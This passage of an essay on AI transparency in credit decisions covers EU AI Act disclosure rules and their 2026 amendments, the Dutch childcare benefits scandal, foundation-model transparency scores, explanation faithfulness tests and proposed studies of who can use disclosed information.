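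The value of an audit depends heavily on the auditor's access. The test described earlier, resubmitting an application with one detail changed, would reveal no problem here, because changing an applicant's group from A to B while keeping her job tenure the same doesn't change her chances. An auditor needs the bank's records to find the gap. Unless the law prevents it, the bank may also choose an undemanding auditor or withhold an unflattering report.

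Lenders can also publish the records. In the United States, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to report the outcome of each application and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, and anyone can download the data. The public version leaves out credit scores, so outsiders cannot check a lender's claim that the scores explain a gap in outcomes between groups.

### What European law requires

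The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, has rules on most of these instruments. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A bank is a deployer if it buys a scoring model, and both provider and deployer if it builds its own.

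In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the high-risk rules, because the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. The dates below reflect these changes.

| Provision | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems must inform deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
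| Article 50 | Providers and deployers must inform people who deal with certain AI systems or see their output | 2 August 2026; for the marking of output from systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Article 86 | Deployers must inform people affected by a decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, but perhaps not before 2 December 2027 in practice |

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. It must come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. The instructions must also cover the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". If the provider decided this was appropriate, the bank might learn about the problem with group A before it refused anyone. Article 13 gives the customer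 and the public no right to these instructions.

Article 50 is mainly about chatbots and synthetic content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, people must know from the start of their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty also covers AI agents, so a lender's staff should know when a customer's agent is writing to them. Providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the duty to identify an AI system doesn't cover systems that only work in the background, so Article 50 doesn't require the lender to tell a customer who deals with the loan officer about the scoring model.

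Under the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in *Obligations on deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the right to an explanation, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. Someone who believes that a significant decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

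The start date of this right is unclear. Article 86 was not postponed, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. A bank that received a request today could argue that it has no high-risk system yet.

An exemption for older systems seems to support the bank's reading, and may outlast the postponement. A high-risk system that was on the market before the rules took effect stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. The European Union also applies the exemption to later copies of the same model, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs a scoring model in 2027 and never has it redesigned might stay exempt indefinitely, which gives it a reason to keep an old model.

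Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this overlap may limit Article 86's practical effect. Article 86 may help most where a person, such as a loan officer, makes the final decision, because the GDPR's rules mainly cover decisions that software makes alone.

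The Act does less for groups than for individuals. Since July 2026, deployers have been allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but the European Union added that this "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Equality bodies can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises it, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. But if the bank never compared its refusals by group, there may be no document showing how they differed.

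The public register became less informative in 2026. If a system's use is on the high-risk list but its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, the provider must still register it but no longer has to summarize the grounds for that conclusion. Authorities can request the full assessment. A journalist who looked up the system would see the provider's conclusion but have little basis for disputing it.

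### Should regulators or customers come first?

Söderlund's 2025 thesis on European law argues that transparency towards oversight bodies is crucial to enforcing the rules on AI. In the loan example, a customer can't demand other people's files, but a regulator with the right powers can compare all 2,000 and order the bank to change its model, which would help even people who never complained. Regulators can also employ specialists and read confidential material without publishing it, so companies have less reason to object that disclosure would help their competitors.

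The argument depends on regulators being ready to do this work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written in mid-2026, found that only a limited number of EU countries had officially notified the Commission of their contact point for the Act, among them Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published one standard, on quality management. Until the other standards are ready, a regulator could receive all of a bank's documentation and still have no agreed test of whether the system is transparent enough.

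Individuals can start a case without a regulator. A manual for businesses from Austria's social affairs ministry describes an explanation as "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court. *Section 4*, part of an independent online guide to the Act, describes individuals' rights as the most likely source of scrutiny that doesn't begin with a regulator. Customers also know facts that a regulator couldn't find in a file, such as the correct start date of a job or why they left the last one.

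But an explanation is only one part of contestability. The customer has to read the letter, recognise the mistake, complain to the right office and reach someone with the authority to change the decision. Suppose 40 of the 600 refusals contain a factual mistake, and half of the remaining customers drop out at each step. The bank would correct only two or three of the 40. If the letter were so clear that every reader recognised the mistake, the bank would correct five.

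Article 86 covers only the explanation. People can complain to a supervisory authority under a separate article, and the GDPR lets them ask for a human review of decisions that software made alone. When a loan officer refuses a customer, the bank therefore has no duty under these rules to reconsider, even if it explains the decision well.

If a government could do only one, giving regulators the bank's combined records would probably do more good than improving the bank's letters. This assumes that the regulator is independent of the organisation it oversees and can make that organisation change. Independence may be harder to ensure when the organisation is part of the state, as the one at fault in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was.

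### Secrecy and complexity in the Netherlands

During the 2010s, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or serious errors in their claims for childcare benefits. Many had made only small mistakes, such as leaving out a signature or failing to prove a minor payment, but had to repay a whole year's benefits or more. The debts often ran to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

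From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International later reported that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications got no information about why the model had flagged each one. That part of the problem came from the model's complexity, and a good attribution method might have helped the officials.

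Explaining the model would not have helped with the rest. When parents asked for their files, the tax office gave some of them almost entirely blacked-out pages. In 2017, one of the office's own lawyers warned in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but parliament didn't learn of the memo until 2020. These facts were easy to understand, but officials kept them from the people who needed them. The most important fact about the model, that it used citizenship as an input, was also secret. Anyone who saw the list of inputs could have asked why citizenship was on it.

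The model was responsible for only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated entire childminding agencies and stopped payments to all the parents who used them. The rule that turned a small mistake into a huge debt was simple and public, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until 2019.

The case supports both sides of the argument about who should get information. Data protection officials had the power to examine the tax office's systems, and in 2021 they fined it €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality, but this was long after the damage was done. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017 but could not force a remedy. The affair came to light largely because a lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking for documents. An oversight body needs the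 power to act on what it learns, and the public needs some information of its own in case the body does nothing.

### How much AI companies disclose

Many organisations build their products on foundation models, large general-purpose models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of the index, measured how much 13 of these companies disclose.

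The index has 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. They cover the resources that went into a model (34 indicators), the model itself, and its distribution, use and effects. One indicator, for instance, requires companies to disclose the five main sources of a particular kind of training data. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. For another six, the researchers collected public information themselves, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

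| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models and what effects the models have. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model.

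The average score in 2025 was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 exaggerates the decline in openness, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that all scored low. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

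A company can publish its model's weights, the numbers inside the model, and still score poorly on transparency. DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish weights, and the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists their scores as 32 and 26. Researchers can download and examine these models without learning much about where the data came from or how people use the models.

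Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher on transparency than those with many consumers, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before signing a contract. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, since the industry as a whole has no strong incentive to provide it.

The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn points by openly describing a harmful practice. It also covers only the developers of foundation models, not the organisations that use them. A bank could build its loan chatbot on a model with a perfect score, and the public would still know nothing about groups A and B.

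### Does disclosure change what organisations do?

The index offers some evidence that public attention affects what companies publish. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies for reports, each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. But the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and Meta went from first to last among the six companies that appeared in all three editions. These figures don't measure whether companies treated anyone better.

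A financial regulator could test this by assigning banks at random to three groups for two years. The first would publish approval rates for different groups of applicants, the second would report them only to the regulator, and the third would do neither. If confidential reporting worked as well as publication, that would strongly support Söderlund's emphasis on oversight bodies.

The regulator would have to check more than the gap in approval rates. A bank could close the gap by cutting approvals in group B from 80% to 60%, which would help nobody. It could also raise group A's approval rate by discouraging weaker applicants from applying, so the regulator should count enquiries as well as applications and check whether more people in group A got loans.

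If random assignment is politically impossible, researchers could use the slow introduction of the AI Act as a weaker alternative. EU countries will have the same high-risk rules from December 2027, but some of their authorities will have had much longer to prepare. Researchers could compare a banking group's branches in countries that set up their authorities early with its branches in countries that did so late. They would need several years of earlier data, because the countries that moved quickly may also differ in other ways.

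### Who can use what they receive?

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's instructions to be "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", but sets no test of whether deployers understand them. A provider could meet the article's other requirements with 200 pages of accurate instructions that loan officers never read.

Researchers could test each kind of disclosure by planting a problem in it and recording who finds it. Customers would receive letters with a wrong starting date, regulators' staff would receive documentation that puts one group's figures in an appendix, and journalists would search a register for a system with a questionable purpose. Some participants in each group would get a short summary and others the full file. The researchers would count how many people both found the problem and took a step that could fix it, such as sending a correction to the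 right office.

Such a test might suggest that different audiences need different versions of the same facts. It could also show that some disclosures help nobody, in which case the organisation could stop producing them.

### Finding a pattern from the outside

Members of group A may suspect that the bank treats them worse, but they see only their own cases. A consumer organisation could collect results from applicants. If it sampled applicants at random and they answered honestly, about 80 people from each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between 60% and 80%.

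People who answer such an appeal are not a random sample. Suppose the bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants in each group, and 10% of approved applicants report their results. Suppose also that 20% of refused applicants in group A report but only 10% in group B do, perhaps because group A has heard rumours about the bank. The organisation then receives 60 refusals and 70 approvals from group A, and 30 refusals and 70 approvals from group B. The refusal rates appear to be 46% and 30%, although the bank refused 30% of applicants in both groups.

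Researchers could find out how serious this problem is by comparing volunteers' reports with a bank's complete records, if the bank allowed it. Repeating this at several banks would show whether the reports usually lead to the same conclusion as the records. If they do, a consumer organisation could use them to ask a regulator for an investigation. Otherwise, affected groups will need official statistics.

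Those statistics are easier to produce for some groups than for others. Banks normally know their customers' age and often their sex, but few in Europe record ethnic origin. A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, could match a bank's records with its own data and publish only the totals. A pilot could show how often the matching fails and whether anyone could identify individual customers from the results.

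### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies say they keep models secret mainly because competitors might copy them and applicants might manipulate them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the worry about copying in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a bare formula would not be enough. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

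This is a sensible procedure, but the court or regulator still has to judge how much harm a disclosure would do. An experiment could help. One team of engineers would try to copy the bank's model using everything the bank proposes to disclose, while another would try using only public information. If the first copy matched 82% of the bank's decisions and the second 81%, the disclosure would do the bank little harm.

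Gaming is harder to assess because some of it is harmless. If customers learn that the bank prefers applicants who have spent a year in the same job, some will wait a year before applying, which may make them safer borrowers, while others will lie about their starting date, which makes the score less useful for everybody. A bank could randomly vary how much detail its refusal letters give, then compare the starting dates in new applications with payroll records. It should also check whether job tenure still predicts repayment among people who received the detailed letters.

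Neither is a very convincing reason not to publish approval rates by group. A competitor can't rebuild a model from two percentages, and an applicant can't use them to improve her score.

### AI literacy and who does the work

The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 version of Article 4 requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy, not to guarantee any particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by citing the burden on smaller companies. The duty has never covered a company's customers, although the amendments also describe literacy as useful to people affected by AI decisions.

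Larsson and colleagues warn that relying on literacy can move the work of scrutiny from companies to individuals, which is plausible but largely untested. A course might teach the loan customer what a counterfactual explanation is and how to request one, so that she is better prepared to find a mistake in her own file. However well she understood statistics, she still couldn't discover the gap between groups A and B, because she would have no access to the figures.

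A trial could compare three ways of spending the same amount of money. The bank would offer some customers a short course on automated decisions, send others a plainer refusal letter with the phone number of someone who can reopen the case, and, for the rest, recheck every refusal close to the cut-off without being asked. Researchers would count the mistakes each approach corrected and the hours it took customers, and report both figures by education and income. The results should include everyone offered the course, even those who never attend, or the course would look better than it is.

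If the course mostly helped well-educated people with free evenings, while the automatic recheck helped everyone, a bank that chose the course would be shifting its own work onto its customers. The researchers should also record how the bank handles complaints afterwards. A company that has paid for training may become more attentive to the customers who use it, or it may start to blame customers for missed deadlines.

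## Can progress at one level make up for gaps at another?

Progress at one level of transparency can make up for some weaknesses at another, but how much depends on the task. A regulator with a bank's records can find unequal refusal rates even if nobody can explain the model. But a customer who wants to correct a mistake needs a true reason for the decision, a letter she can understand and an office that will reopen her case. If any one of these is missing, the other two won't help her.

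Haresamudram and colleagues argue that building trust in AI requires considering all three levels. This is too strong if trust is the only aim, because people can come to trust a system without learning anything important about it.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this with a deliberately unfair model that predicted Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had built the model. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of that plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the model's rule.

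People who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Their trust scores averaged 25.3, against 16.8 in the group that saw the least. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the least noticed a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other two groups. Nobody fully worked out the rule. The screen also showed the model's accuracy as 93.7%, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

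The claim that all three levels matter is more convincing if the aim is to help people do something, such as correct a mistake or detect discrimination.

### How the levels come apart

A faithful explanation can be useless to the person who receives it. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that asks someone to change their age or race. A bank could truthfully tell a customer that it would have lent to her if she were ten years younger, but she couldn't act on that. They also mention a heat map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. This doesn't help a radiologist who has already found the lesion and wants to know what to do next.

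A clear explanation can be false, like a letter that blames missed payments when the model relied on the customer's postcode. *How do I fool you?* (2019), an early study of misleading explanations, points out that very different explanations can all match a model's outputs closely. A bank could therefore pick one that leaves out the feature customers would object to and still report a good match.

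A public report can be accurate without helping anyone it describes. Suppose the bank publishes its loan approval rates, 60% for group A and 80% for group B. Newspapers write about the gap, but a customer whose file has the wrong starting date for her job still has no loan. She can't tell from the two percentages whether the bank refused her by mistake, or whom to ask.

### Where one level depends on another

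Take again the 40 refused customers with a mistake in their files, and suppose they check only the entries that their letters name. The number of mistakes the bank corrects is

40 × (share of letters that name the mistaken entry) × (share of those customers who notice and appeal) × (share of those appeals that succeed)

These shares depend mainly on the algorithmic, interaction and social levels, respectively. If they are 30%, 50% and 50%, the bank corrects three of the 40 mistakes. It could double that by handling every appeal properly, or by writing letters so clear that every customer who could spot the mistake did so. Good work at one level can therefore compensate for mediocre work at another. But while only 30% of letters name the right entry, the bank can't correct more than 12 mistakes, however clear its letters are and however well it handles appeals. If it has no appeals office,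 it can't correct any, even with perfect explanations.

Explanations can mislead auditors too. Afroogh and colleagues describe an explanation that suggested a criminal justice model depended on race, when it more likely depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. The opposite error would be worse, because an auditor might clear a model that did use race. An auditor who finds a gap by comparing outcomes may still need a faithful account of the model to tell the bank what to change.

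### Putting faithfulness first

These examples are a good reason to work on faithfulness first. A clearer letter only makes a false reason more persuasive, and most readers can't tell that it is false. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular explanation methods systematically give importance to inputs unrelated to what the model is predicting. They want researchers to define the problem formally, then design methods and tests to fit it.

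Faithfulness tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The lender's letter can list only two reasons.

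A different letter would score best on each of two common tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far the risk falls when the named factors return to normal. Sufficiency measures how much of the risk remains when only the named factors are bad.

| Reasons in the letter | Fall in risk when both return to normal | Risk when only these two are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and credit applications | 5.5 | 5.5 |
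| Late payments and short credit history | 7 | 3 |

Both letters are about the same applicant and the same model, but the second is more faithful by the first test and less so by the other.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their method would split the shared 4 points equally, with 2 each for credit history and credit use, so the letter would name late payments and credit applications instead. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the risk by 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

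US rules don't settle which letter is better. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and these must accurately describe the factors they considered, but lenders can choose the reasons in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues note that the letters are meant both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications. The second purpose counts against the Shapley ranking, but ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a perfect replacement. If a lender adds a single penalty when either or both of two factors are bad, an applicant with both gains nothing by correcting only one, so that ranking would leave both out.

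A letter that gives reasons has to be faithful, but researchers can't finish work on faithfulness before deciding what the letter is for. Haufe and colleagues seem to accept this, since they expect formal work to produce "diverse use-case-dependent notions of explanation correctness". Some users may not need a faithful explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for someone who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer, since a link to a source might serve that person better.

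### Putting definitions and purposes first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field was wrong to invent methods before deciding what they should achieve. The 34 people in their survey reported using 40 different methods, and almost a quarter said they hadn't known which to choose. The researchers want each paper to define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that suits the goal, describe a real use, and evaluate the method with the people who would use it.

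Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer possible objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on and should be replaced. They reply that foundations include goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about present ones. Another is that informal work helps people now, while foundations could take years. They reply that clear principles would prevent wasted effort and lead to larger advances later, which is plausible but hard to demonstrate in advance. The engineers who traced Claude's foreign-language replies to its training data used a method that often got details wrong.

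One objection is that explainability might develop as deep learning did, with practical methods coming long before any theory that explained them. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because predictions measurably improved, and that explainability has none.

I think that is right about the past, but it supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. Researchers could create a signal by counting something people already care about, such as corrected refusals, without first agreeing on what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues come close to this when they propose checking whether automated scores predict how well people perform a specific task, and they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods in the meantime.

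### Explaining a system without opening it

*Explainable AI Reloaded*, by Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, starts from the fact that companies run the most popular language models on their own servers, where outsiders can't inspect the weights. Most people would gain little from inspecting them anyway. Ehsan and Riedl judge an explanation by what someone can do with it, and they ask how knowing what activates neuron 2142 would help a high-school student use ChatGPT for homework.

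One of their alternatives is 4W records. Another is to test a language model from the outside by splitting a hard question into smaller ones that the user can check more easily. A third is for designers to tell users about "seams", the mismatches between the conditions they planned for and those in which people use the system. For example, a map of where the Wi-Fi fails in a house shows the seams in a network. The bank could similarly warn its officers that the model learned almost entirely from salaried applicants.

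This approach conflicts less with the demand for faithfulness than it seems to. All eight faithfulness tests that Shanklin and colleagues analysed compare the model's scores for different inputs, so an outsider who can obtain those scores can run the tests without seeing the model's internals.

But the bank can't warn anyone about a seam until somebody discovers it. An officer could read every note from her colleagues and never suspect that the model uses postcodes. Changing the postcode and running the model again would reveal this, but only if someone thought to try it. Tools that look inside the model can suggest what to try.

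### Replacing explanations with verification

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanation for users with four other kinds of work. The most important is verification, in which experts in a field test an AI system's outputs and certify its performance. Researchers would also study when an AI's output counts as knowledge, and designers would create different ways for different users, such as children and patients, to get verified results. Developers would still examine the insides of models but would not present their findings as an explanation of the real world.

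The comparison is with medicine, where doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical tests showed that it is effective. Patients rely on their doctor and pharmacist. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

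Afroogh and colleagues argue in part that any account of a complex model simple enough for users will be inaccurate. They add that having experts check the explanations would not solve this, because an expert who approves an unfaithful explanation creates "expert-endorsed misinformation".

A single counterfactual avoids the dilemma because it can be both short and true. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes much the same dilemma and proposes reducing it by settling the content of an explanation before adapting the wording to the reader. The bank could send a nurse and an accountant differently worded letters containing the same fact.

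Verification also works less well for individuals than for systems. A certificate might show that the bank's model is right about 90% of applicants, but the model will still refuse a customer because of a wrong starting date. An expert who rechecks the file sees the same wrong date. The customer knows the right one, but has no reason to mention it unless the bank tells her it mattered.

Experts have biases too. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), computer science students' trust in a model was associated with how faithful its explanations were, while doctors' trust was associated with how well the explanations matched their expectations. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and did not test verification, so the study only suggests a risk that a panel of experienced loan officers might certify a model because it repeats their mistakes.

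### One definition or several?

Haresamudram and colleagues trace research gaps to the fragmented concept of transparency. A single definition would make papers easier to compare, but it would have to cover both an engineer's tests and a customer's appeal against a decision. A definition that broad would probably let success with one count as success with the other.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with the audience. It distinguishes developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and the people the decisions are about, and matches explanation methods to each group. For the bank, this could lead to four definitions, each with different tests.

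| Audience and purpose | The system is transparent if | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer: find faults | Explanations predict how the score reacts to changes | Change the inputs and compare |
| Loan officer: know when to overrule | The screen helps her tell good advice from bad | Old loans with known outcomes |
| Customer: correct a mistake | The letter leads her to the mistake and to someone who can fix it | Share of planted mistakes that the bank corrects |
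| Regulator: find unfair patterns | The records show how the bank treats each group | Share of unfair models that staff detect |

A bank might choose whichever definition of transparency it already meets. It could pass the engineer's test and then advertise its model to customers as "transparent". This would be harder if the bank had to name the audience and the test whenever it called a model transparent. Regulators could also decide which definitions a bank has to meet.

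*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) offers a compromise by defining an explanation as correct information that measurably helps a representative of some group understand a particular thing, in a stated context and for a stated goal. Researchers could share this definition without having to agree on the group, the thing to be understood, the context or the goal. But the definition requires the information to be "provably correct" without settling which faithfulness test should decide that. It also covers only understanding, and a customer can understand a refusal without getting it reversed.

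Several precise definitions in a common form therefore seem better than one general definition. Fragmentation does the most harm when researchers don't say which meaning they are using, or when groups with related problems ignore each other. Dhar and colleagues observe that traditional explainability researchers and mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly work separately. A common form might at least help them notice when they are testing the same thing.

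### One study for all four positions

Researchers could compare the four positions by testing one bank's lending system with all its audiences. They would use the bank's real model and old applications, but volunteers would play the applicants, because giving real customers false reasons would be wrong. Each volunteer would get a fact sheet about the applicant they were playing and a bonus if they got a mistaken refusal reversed. Real loan officers and regulators' staff would take part, and the researchers would randomly assign everyone to one of six groups.

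| Group | What people get besides the decision |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| General explanation | The attribution that does best on a standard faithfulness test, in the same form for everyone |
| Tailored explanation | A faithful explanation designed for each audience and its task |
| False explanation | The tailored design, with plausible reasons taken from a different model |
| Outside the model | Colleagues' notes, known weak points and a tool for trying changed applications |
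| Expert verification | Test results for the model, and a specialist's recheck of refusals near the cut-off |

The researchers could measure faithfulness with a test that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes for language models. An observer predicts what the model will do with a slightly changed case, once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation raises correct predictions from 65% to 80%, it scores 15 points. The researchers should also run comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, in case the ranking depends on which test they use.

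For officers, the study would record both kinds of reliance and the number of correct decisions. For applicants, it would count the planted mistakes the bank corrected, through an appeal or a specialist's recheck, and the correct refusals the bank reversed. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of mistakes corrected would require about 200 applicants per group, or 1,200 in all.

The regulators' staff would examine several versions of the model, some of which treated two groups unequally. Half the staff would see the records of all applicants, and the other half would see only a sample of refusals. The researchers would count how many unfair models the staff identified and how many fair ones they wrongly flagged as unfair. If staff with full records did equally well whether the explanations were true or false, that would be strong evidence that regulators can find unequal treatment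 without algorithmic transparency.

Studies of explanations should not use satisfaction as a main result. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people were about equally satisfied with an AI agent whether its explanations were empty or useful, and their satisfaction had almost no correlation with their errors (−0.07). Their ratings of how much the explanations explained had a somewhat stronger correlation with errors (−0.32), but it was still too weak for the ratings to replace an error count.

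| Position | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness first | More faithful explanations lead to better decisions and more corrected mistakes, and false ones do worse than none | The general explanation scores well on faithfulness but helps people no more than no explanation |
| Definitions and purposes first | Tailored explanations beat equally faithful general ones, and different audiences need different designs | The general explanation works best for everyone |
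| Explain without opening the model | The outside group does as well as the tailored group, including on unfamiliar mistakes | It does well only on problems that colleagues have already met |
| Verification instead of explanation | Verification leads to better decisions and corrects more mistakes for the same hours of work | Applicants with letters correct many mistakes that specialists miss |

If false explanations did great harm and tailored explanations did much better than general ones, faithfulness and purpose would both matter, and deciding which comes first would be much less important. If false explanations did no worse than true ones, the case for faithfulness would be weaker, but so would the case for sending customers better-designed explanations, because people would apparently be ignoring the content.

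The best approach may also differ between audiences. Officers might benefit most from verification, applicants from tailored letters, and regulators from complete records. A bank would then need all three, and improving one would not justify neglecting the others.
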